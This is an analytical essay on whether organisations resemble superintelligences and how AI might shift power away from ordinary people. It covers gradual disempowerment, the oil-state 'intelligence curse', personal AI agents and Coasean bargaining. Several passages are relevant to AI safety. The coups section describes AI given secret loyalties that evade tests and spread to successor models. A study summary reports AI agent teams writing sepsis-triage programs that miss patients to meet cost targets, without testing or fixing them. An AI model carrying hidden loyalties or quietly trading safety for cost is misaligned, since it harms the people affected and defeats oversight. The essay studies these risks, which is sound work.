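Psychologists have tried to measure how intelligent groups are. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor, general intelligence, typically accounts for 30–50% of the variation in their scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave 40 groups of three people a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over scarce resources. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups. It also predicted how well each group then played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one). A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, found a factor of almost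 the same size.

Across the two studies, a group's score on the factor correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and if no one dominated the conversation. This gives Hillis some support, because it suggests that a group's ability depends heavily on how its members work together.

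*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people, and again found strong support for a general factor. How a group collaborated predicted its score better than its members' skills did. However, Woolley was one of the researchers, and others have been less convinced.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six of the earlier samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried. A group that makes no effort will score badly on every task, which makes the tasks look related even if no collective intelligence exists. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this.

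The record of replication is more worrying. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. Across the studies they pooled, the factor's correlation with performance on a further task averaged 0.26, about half what the original draughts experiment found. Most of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, concluded that the data fit a more complicated model with three factors, which are collective memory, attention and reasoning. A single general factor may exist, but the evidence for it is weaker than the early results suggested.

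A general factor would show only that groups that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, not that groups beat individuals. Older experiments collected by AI Impacts compared groups with individuals, and groups did better in most of them. In a 1932 experiment, groups of four solved logic and word problems much more often than individuals did, partly because members caught each other's mistakes. In a 1952 experiment with puzzles like Twenty Questions, groups also beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. All this research concerns small groups working for a few hours, so it would be rash to draw conclusions from it about a company with 100,000 employees.

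The sceptics are right that an organisation is not a machine superintelligence, or anything close to one, so it is a mistake to argue that machine superintelligence must be safe because people have lived with corporations for centuries. But their objection is much weaker against Hillis's claim that organisations can overpower individuals. When one reader objected to Benthall that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, another replied that they rule the world anyway. Hillis's main example, following every bill through Congress, is work that can easily be divided among many people, and so is handling a million insurance claims. An insurer does not need to be cleverer than a patient to win a dispute if it has a specialist for each part of the argument and can wait longer.

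### The long-run record

Gopnik accepted the comparison between organisations and superintelligences but disputed Hillis's conclusion. If powerful agents with their own goals had appeared during industrialisation, one might have expected people's goals to suffer. People who grazed sheep on common land did lose out, but on average people became healthier, and fewer died in accidents or from lightning strikes. She saw no reason in principle why corporations' goals had to be misaligned with ours.

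The figures support her. In 1800 no country had a life expectancy much above 40 years, while the United Nations put the world average at 73.3 years in 2024. The World Bank now defines extreme poverty as living on less than three dollars a day, adjusted for differences in prices. By that standard, the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990, more than two in five, to about 800 million in 2025, or one in ten.

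All of this also depended on scientific discoveries and on people's own work, but organisations were often indispensable. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The vaccine was already old when the World Health Organization and national governments set out to eradicate the disease. They added the capacity to trace outbreaks village by village until the last natural case in 1977, which no individual could have done.

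We also have good reason to expect organisations to serve people much of the time. A company needs customers, staff and suppliers, most of whom can go elsewhere. Arbital adds that the people who run it have consciences and can go to prison. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the employees who arranged it would bear most of the risk. Yudkowsky concludes that corporations seldom act against the personal interests of all their executives, directors, employees and shareholders at once.

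That list leaves out customers and neighbours. Tobacco companies served their shareholders and staff well for decades while misleading smokers about cancer. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century, yet world life expectancy roughly doubled over the same period. Average welfare can therefore rise while some organisations are badly misaligned. It can also rise because of organisations whose goals have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Adam Smith pointed out that we do not rely on the baker's benevolence for our bread. A baker who cares only about money will still feed the town if honest bread is the most profitable kind. In Victorian Britain it often was not, and many bakers whitened cheap flour with alum until the law and public inspectors made that harder.

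Hillis replied to Gopnik that "it's a matter of power balance". He agreed that people can influence organisations' goals, but feared that technology was tipping the balance, because it had done more to help large corporations co-ordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence them.

Some of the history fits this reply. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in Glasgow fell from about 35 years in the early 1820s to about 27 around 1840, as the city's industry and population grew. Szreter attributes much of the later recovery in British cities to municipal spending on water and sewers, which became easier to win after many working men gained the vote. On this account, industrial growth did not improve city dwellers' health until they had some power over their government.

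China is a harder case for Hillis. The World Bank credits it with lifting almost 800 million people out of extreme poverty in four decades, under a government they could not vote out. Yet the Communist Party had earlier caused a famine that killed tens of millions, and it kept the policies that caused the famine while people starved. A powerful organisation can therefore do a great deal of good without being accountable to the people it governs. But those people have no way to stop it when it does harm, and average incomes in the good decades do not measure that.

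Hillis gave little evidence for his separate claim that technology is now tipping the balance. He called technology's effect on individuals "a mixed bag" and pointed to the recent arrival of the first two trillion-dollar companies. But a company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn, and the company may earn that money by giving people what they want.

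## The case that AI will make organisations less dependent on people

Adam Smith's baker feeds the town because the townspeople have money, and they have money because somebody needs their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could undo this arrangement without any machine rebelling and without anyone planning it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
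2. People keep them in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one system makes losses in the others more likely.
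6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

The second step matters most. A company that needs skilled staff has to offer them a decent living, whether or not its directors care about them. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens are healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the influence people have from being needed, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

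### What organisations need people for

Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and by the measure Kulveit and colleagues use, labour has received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. So the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. If companies replace their workers with AI, they also remove the wages those workers spent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones, but AI may be able to do those too.

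Competition then rewards firms that replace people with AI. A firm that keeps a person in charge of every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. It takes years to train an accountant, but a company can copy a working AI system for the price of the computing. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, and have few such obligations for software. Students who expect a skill to lose its value will not bother to learn it, which gives employers another reason to automate. Alchian's selection argument applies here too, so this can happen even if no manager wants to replace people.

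States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make governments more inclusive. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order and on a population that could revolt. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. Robodebt was an early, small-scale example of software replacing officials who might have objected.

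The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems come to write, select and read much of what circulates, an idea could flourish without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak, because Sydney was spread mostly by people, who did so because it amused or alarmed them.

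### Why the losses might compound

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy stopped providing for people, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem from the economy to the state. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. If citizens live on the government's payments instead, they need the government more than it needs them. The companies that profit from automation can also use the money to lobby against limits on it, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing the law and public attitudes.

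In the milder outcome, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the harsher one, AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

One objection is that owners and voters would keep their legal control. Under present law, the profits of a fully automated factory belong to its shareholders. If they want houses and holidays, the economy will still produce them, and people who have lost their wages can vote to tax the shareholders. This is a good answer to the idea that production would stop serving anyone, but it is less reassuring for people who own little. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households hold almost nine-tenths of the shares that households own. Legal rights also need a state willing to enforce them, and step five gives reasons to doubt that it always would be.

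Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrialists even though they started with most of the wealth. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many stayed rich, so their history supports the milder outcome much better than the harsher one.

Another reply is that AI could help people notice what is happening and resist it. An AI adviser could read a full tax bill and tell a voter how it would affect her household. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. But people have leverage because organisations depend on them, and advice cannot replace that leverage. A clerk who understands why her employer no longer needs her is in no better position to ask for a raise. Good advice would help most while votes and strikes still have force,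 so it matters a great deal whether people get it before organisations stop needing them.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power, whether by voting or by revolt. For example, Silicon Valley firms offer free laundry because programmers are scarce and could work elsewhere.

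A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource, usually oil, instead of taxes on its people, so its rulers earn nothing extra by building schools. Such states often do badly, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale, because oil production still needs some workers and the oil eventually runs out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

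Proponents argue that even if parents always want human teachers, somebody has to fund the schools, and a state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to do so.

Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that oil does not determine how rulers behave. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, and each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that the threat of revolt pushed rulers in generous autocracies such as Oman to share the money. Drago and Laine accept this but think that AI surveillance and drones would remove the threat. They therefore put their hope in strong democratic institutions, as in Norway, and in economies where human work still matters.

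### What oil did to democracy

The comparison depends on the evidence that oil income frees governments from relying on their citizens. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews dozens of studies, most of which find that oil helps autocracies survive. No autocracy with a high oil and gas income had successfully become a democracy since 1960. In a field experiment in Indonesia, Laura Paler found that people monitored their officials more closely when public money came from taxes, but not when it came from a windfall. This is direct evidence for the mechanism that Drago and Laine have in mind, though it comes from a single district.

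Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, so Saudi Arabia might have been an autocracy anyway. They compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. They found no such link, and in many of their tests greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

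Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the long period had hidden a recent change. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers. Oil producers still became somewhat more democratic, so comparing each country with its own past showed no curse, but they fell behind other countries.

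This seems the better reading of the data, but the effect is modest. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one to five points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether they date the change to 1980 or 1984. Oil explained only about 3% of the variation in scores among oil producers after 1984, though Andersen and Ross think their method understates oil's effect on autocracies.

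A later study, Andersen, Hamang and Ross's *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), followed 36 countries past their peak year of oil production. Their democracy scores had been flat relative to the general trend, then rose about nine points out of 100 over 15 years. Government revenue fell, and pro-democracy protests increased. The timing is hard to explain if oil has no effect, although Ross is an author of this study too. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses petroleum geology to isolate the part of oil production that politics could not have caused, and also finds that oil impedes democracy.

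For countries that are already democratic, the evidence is much less clear. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and some find harm only in poorer ones. Guyana, for example, discovered vast offshore reserves in 2015. Its government later delayed an election and, after losing it in 2020, refused for five months to accept defeat. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame the crisis on winner-takes-all elections in an ethnically divided country, and note that it began before much oil was flowing. Guyana had also seen disputed elections and political violence long before the discovery. Oil now provides more than 37% of the government's revenue, but it is still early to say how this will affect the country's democracy.

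The history of oil states gives the intelligence curse some support, but mainly as a warning to autocracies. The effect also seems to depend heavily on who receives the income. Oil did its clearest political damage after governments took direct control of the profits. AI profits now go to private companies and governments have to tax them, which is closer to how oil worked before governments took control. That may protect democracy from the danger of direct government control of the profits, but it leaves the companies very powerful. The oil states also still needed human soldiers, so we cannot learn from their history what would happen if a government no longer needed them.

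### When a few people control the machines

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, agrees that AI could end the mutual dependence of elites and workers, but he sees a conflict among people in which one side uses AI against the other. He thinks we should worry about "who controls those who control the AI". Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen but think that AI systems could also end up with power that no human group holds.

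*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most direct version of Carvalho's worry. A coup needs many helpers, and the helpers can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the city, but elite units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Developers could give a system a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and the system could pass that loyalty on to the models it helps to build. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

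Like gradual disempowerment, these dangers arise when organisations depend less on people. But a coup requires AI that does exactly what its principal wants, while in gradual disempowerment perhaps nobody is in control. The remedies can therefore conflict. A powerful state that taxes AI companies and supports everyone would protect people from the loss of their wages, but it would also be more worth seizing. Davidson and his co-authors recommend building AI to obey the law above any individual, checking models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Governments still have time to adopt such rules, because no army can yet do without soldiers.

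### What the figures show in 2026

The International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, reports that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of American national income in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This is what the argument predicts, but it is poor evidence that AI is the cause. The share was close to 58% in 1970, and most of the fall since then came before anyone had heard of ChatGPT. It also says nothing directly about living standards, since a smaller share of a larger economy can still be more money. (The figure of 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use comes from a different measure, which adds an estimate for the self-employed, so the gap between the two numbers is not a ten-point fall.)

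Layoffs are easier to connect to AI, because companies give reasons for them. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers lay off or dismiss more than one and a half million people in an ordinary month, so this is about a third of 1% of the total over that period. The count could be too high, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway rather than admit to weak sales, or too low, because others may automate without saying so.

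A count of layoffs also misses people whom companies never hire. An early essay in *The Intelligence Curse* predicts "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop recruiting beginners and then lay off staff at higher and higher levels. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, gives some support for the first stage. It uses records from the largest American payroll company to show that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The comparison accounts for problems that affect a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, but not for every reason a firm might need fewer juniors.

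There is little sign of the later stages. HRD America (December 2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, reports unemployment at 4.0% and stalled hiring. People who have jobs are keeping them, but those looking for their first job are having trouble finding one. Slow hiring has many possible causes, and the overall figures do not show which ones apply here.

Low unemployment does not refute the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise for years as AI takes over tasks, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. If that is right, a healthy labour market is weak evidence about what comes next. But an argument that fits both rising and falling wages is hard to test, and its supporters should say which figures would change their minds. The best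 candidate is probably workers' share of national income, tracked over a decade.

AI may also create new kinds of work. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Goldman already finds 319,000 more construction jobs linked to data centres than expected from the earlier trend, which is more than the number of AI layoffs it counts. However, few laid-off marketing staff will become electricians. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking it, just as factory workers went from doing the work by hand to minding the machines.

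The main question is whether a person who checks an AI's work improves it enough to justify the delay. In chess, a strong player with a computer could for some years beat a computer playing alone, but today the player adds almost nothing. Many jobs are less clearly defined than chess, and customers, courts and insurers may insist on a responsible human for a long time. Both sides tend to miss Carvalho's point that people may stop learning difficult skills once AI has them, so the standard that AI must beat could fall while AI improves.

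### Teams of AI agents

If organisations replace their staff with AI agents, it matters how those agents behave together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five of Anthropic's Claude models to test whether an organisation made entirely of well-behaved agents would itself behave well.

In one task, the AI had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The AI could not meet both targets, so it had to choose between safety and money. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent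 divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

The teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two of the other models and five points or less with the remaining two. In a second task, on a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. A company therefore could not predict a team's behaviour from its model's capability or from the same team's results on another task.

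The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem if they noticed it. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to four points. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender. It also relied on another AI model to label the behaviour in the transcripts, and that model was given the outcome of each run, which could have biased its labels.

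Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change anyone's code.

This supports one part of the case for gradual disempowerment, that a system can drift from people's interests while each AI in it follows its own instructions. It does not show that AI teams are worse than human ones, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not test any people. Human teams can fail too. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open because each member of staff assumed that closing or checking them was somebody else's job.

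## The case for AI as an extension of individual intelligence

AI agents can work for individuals as well as for organisations, and Hillis ended his essay with the hope that they would. In the last of his four scenarios in Brockman's *Possible Minds*, the machines work for the goals of humanity as a whole rather than allying with one another. Hillis writes that they "could make our weak individual intelligences strong". They help solve the problems organisations have created, and they restore the balance of power between the individual and the corporation, and between the citizen and the state, by sharing out the capacity that organisations now hold.

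He thinks this is plausible because people have some choice in what they build and have often used technology to extend their own powers, as they did with aeroplanes. His closing remarks on Wiener suggest another reason, although he does not present it as one. He describes cybernetics as the study of how the weak can control the strong, as a helmsman steers a ship with light pressure on the tiller. On this view, a person can influence a corporation without being as powerful as it is, but she needs to know where it is heading and to have something that amplifies her response.

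The comparison with aeroplanes is less encouraging than Hillis makes it sound. Most people fly by buying a ticket from an airline, which decides where the aeroplane goes, and air forces use aeroplanes too. His scenario also combines two aims that can conflict. A machine that served humanity as a whole would sometimes have to refuse a person's request for help against his neighbours, which a perfect extension of that person's mind would grant.

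### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea that computers could extend people's minds is decades old. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) compared people and computers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect depends on the tree for food, and the tree cannot reproduce without it.

In 1957 Licklider kept a record of what he did during his working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two had measured the noise in the same way. It took him several hours to convert the figures and a few seconds to see the answer. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they involved.

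He studied only himself and admitted that he might not be typical. But if his figure is right, Amdahl's formula shows that he would have worked less than seven times as fast even if a computer had done all the clerical work instantly. He would probably have gained more from being able to work on the problems he had been avoiding.

In Licklider's partnership, people set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results, and computers do the routine work in between. He contrasted this with automated systems, where people do only what the engineers could not automate and so are there "more to help than to be helped". He did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines would probably do most thinking better than people eventually, as they now do in chess, and wrote that this might take ten years or five hundred.

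*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gave a fuller account of how such a partnership would work. In its best-known example, an architect designs a house on a screen, and a computer "clerk" works out that glare from one window will dazzle drivers on the road above between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

Engelbart thought that people seldom reach the limits of their intelligence. They cope with complicated problems by breaking them into small steps, and their culture gives them four kinds of help:

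- artefacts, such as pencils and computers
- language, including the concepts with which they divide up the world
- methods for organising their work
- training in how to use the other three

Engelbart treated a person and the aids they use as one system, because a change in any part affects what the others can do. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages from old drafts. It would save some typing, but most of the benefit would come from new habits. A writer who could rearrange a draft so easily might start by putting down thoughts in any order, and could then follow a more complicated line of argument. That would make it worth keeping better files, which would in turn allow more ambitious work.

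If Engelbart was right, giving everyone the same AI would not make everyone equally capable. A tenant who does not know that the law limits what a landlord can deduct from a deposit may never ask the AI about it. Organisations already have specialised language, written procedures and training departments, although their old habits may be harder to change than an individual's.

Neither man was trying to protect individuals from organisations. Engelbart wanted to help diplomats, executives, scientists and lawyers, and he wrote his report for the US Air Force, which funded the work. Hillis turned the idea into a remedy for the power of organisations.

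### Personal superintelligence

The best-known recent version comes from a corporation, Meta, in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter Mark Zuckerberg published in July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that the open question was what people would direct it towards. He claimed that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work and have humanity live on "a dole of its output". Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence that helps them achieve their own goals, create what they want to see in the world and be better friends. He argued that people have always made progress by pursuing their own aspirations. Two hundred years ago, 90% of people were farmers growing food to survive, and technology has since freed most people to do other things.

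Zuckerberg's vision also suits Meta's business. Meta sells glasses that see and hear what their wearers see and hear, and he expects such glasses to become people's main computers. He also cites Meta's ability to reach billions of people through its existing products. TechSpot noted that he published the letter just before the company's quarterly results, with few details of any new product. The research company Forrester, in *Meta: So Long, Metaverse; Hello, Superintelligence*, thought AI would help protect Meta's growth if an antitrust case or public opinion turned against its apps. In Forrester's survey, 52% of American adults who use the internet felt more negative about social media than a year earlier.

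A commercial motive does not make the promise false. Adam Smith's baker had one too, but his customers pay for the bread, whereas Meta earned almost all its 2025 revenue from advertisers. The company that designed its feed to pursue engagement would be running an adviser that knows its users "deeply", so people would need some assurance about whose interests the adviser serves.

One safeguard would be an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own hardware. Meta had released many of its models this way, but Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that the company would have to be careful about what it released because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) interpreted this as a sign that Meta might release less.

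### What organisations can do that individuals cannot

Neither Hillis nor Zuckerberg explains in much detail what capacity people would gain. When an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's operation, the insurer has several advantages in the dispute, and a personal AI could reduce most of them.

| Capacity | What the insurer has | What a personal AI could do for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Doctors and lawyers on its staff | Explain the policy, the medical evidence and the rules for appeals |
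| Records | A file of every letter and call | Keep a similar file and search it |
| Attention to detail | Staff who check each claim against the policy | Notice that the refusal relies on the wrong clause |
| Persistence | Employees whose job is to handle disputes | Meet each deadline and follow up each unanswered letter |
| Negotiation | Practice from thousands of earlier disputes | Estimate a fair settlement, then draft offers and replies |
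| Coordination | One strategy for all similar claims | Find other patients in the same position and help them to act together |

Some of the gap between the patient and the insurer would remain. The patient's AI can organise her own papers, but it cannot see what the insurer paid in similar cases unless somebody discloses it. It also cannot give her the money for a $40,000 operation while the appeal is going on, and the insurer can afford to wait.

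The AI also has no legal authority. It cannot certify that the operation is necessary or overturn the insurer's decision, and many courts allow only a licensed lawyer to represent someone else. If the patient wins and the insurer still does not pay, she needs a state willing to use force to collect the money.

AI would therefore help most when people already have a right that they lack the time or knowledge to use. If the policy clearly excludes the operation, a better letter is unlikely to change the result. The insurer can buy AI as well, so the outcome also depends on which side gains more from it.

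Coordination is the most important item in the table because it can give people leverage they lack individually. An insurer can ignore one well-informed patient more easily than ten thousand who threaten to leave together.

### Why firms exist

The economist Ronald Coase explained why people so often leave coordination to organisations. As a student in London around 1930, he learned that prices coordinate the economy with no one in charge. Many economists also thought that Lenin's plan to run Russia as one big factory was impossible. Yet the West had factories, some very large, and managers planned what happened inside them.

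Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. His Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), added the costs of inspecting the goods and settling disputes. Economists call these transaction costs. A firm avoids many of them by replacing a long series of contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. A worker usually moves to another department because a manager tells him to, not because the price of his labour has risen there.

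If AI makes contracts very cheap, individuals might be able to do together what now requires a firm. But AI can make management cheaper too, as the blogger arcove points out in *Cores and Seams* (2026), which imagines a large firm with one employee or none. Suppose a firm can manage a task itself for $8 or arrange it by contract for $10. If AI cuts the cost of the contract to $2, the firm should contract the task out, unless AI also cuts the cost of managing it to $1. We therefore can't tell from Coase's theory whether AI will make organisations smaller.

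Coase's second famous idea concerns people who harm others, such as a factory owner whose smoke drifts over a neighbour's garden. Economists usually recommended a tax or other government action. Coase replied that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would agree on whatever arrangement produced the most wealth, whichever side the law initially favoured. Others named this the Coase theorem, but Coase saw it as a step towards studying the real world, where bargaining is expensive and legal rights therefore matter a great deal.

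### Bargaining through AI agents

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, thinks AI could bring the real world much closer to the theorem. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), which he wrote in a personal capacity, he proposes that everyone should have an AI agent that learns what they want and negotiates for them. For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could set a price for diesel lorries to use their street. A delivery company's agent would pay or choose another route, and ambulances would pass free. If a factory owner wanted to increase emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form what Krier calls "a powerful digital union" and demand compensation.

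Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British government's funding agency ARIA, describes a similar future in which AI agents are "our faithful representatives". Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious. They expect agents to make it easier to search, communicate and draw up contracts, but also to cause congestion and help sellers obscure their prices. They leave open whether people would be better off overall. Job applications are an early example of congestion. A reader of Krier's essay complained that applicants can now send out hundreds of tailored CVs, which makes it harder for employers to tell who really wants the job.

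Cheaper bargaining could prevent some plans that do more harm than good. Suppose a firm plans night deliveries that are worth $6,000 to it. The noise would cost each of 200 residents $50, or $10,000 in all. But if organising costs each resident $60 in time and fees, nobody has a reason to act and the deliveries begin.

Now suppose AI agents reduce the cost of organising to $2 per resident. If the law allows the deliveries, the residents can offer the firm $6,400 to stop them. Each resident pays $32 plus the $2 for organising, which is $16 less than the noise would have cost them, and the firm makes $400 more than it would have made from the deliveries.

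If the law instead gives residents a right to quiet, the firm has to buy their consent, and $6,000 does not cover their losses. The plan fails in both cases, as the Coase theorem predicts, but in the first the residents are $6,800 poorer. Krier accepts that somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and leaves that to the courts and democratic politics. He also notes that a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the money. He would therefore give poorer people vouchers for AI agents, and settle some community questions by equal votes instead of payments.

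### Letting the neighbours pay

Even at $2 each, every resident can see that he does better by staying out. If one person refuses to join and the other 199 still buy off the firm, they each pay 16 cents more and he gets a quiet night for free. The deal costs each member less than the noise would as long as at least 134 people join, so up to 66 could leave the others to pay.

*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) argues that economists had overlooked this problem. If bargaining is really voluntary, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who join bargain. In their model, the results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even a very small transaction cost can prevent the efficient result. A $2 fee might therefore stop people from acting even when action would be worth the fee.

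People are more co-operative than the model implies. In an experiment by Hong and Lim (2016), volunteers playing a version of this game fell short of the best result, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups. AI agents could also make conditional promises easy to arrange. A resident might agree to pay only if 190 others do, which makes it riskier for any of them to stay out. If too many still refuse, the local council can ban the deliveries or charge everyone for stopping them, but then the residents need a government that will act for them.

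*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies a similar argument to automation. In its model, a firm that automates too much harms other firms through the market for their products, and a deal between the firm and its own workers does not address that harm. The firms could agree among themselves to automate less, but each would profit by breaking the agreement, however easy it was to negotiate. If this is right, easier bargaining will not by itself prevent the loss of wages that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

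Bluffing is also a problem. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a club, each privately entering the lowest price they would accept, and software would turn these figures into a single offer. He argues that the owners would do best to be honest, because asking too much might kill the deal. But if the offer depends on their figures, each owner can still gain by asking for a little more and hoping the deal goes through. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary scheme can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy. Faster agents do not remove this limit, and a loyal agent may bluff on its user's behalf.

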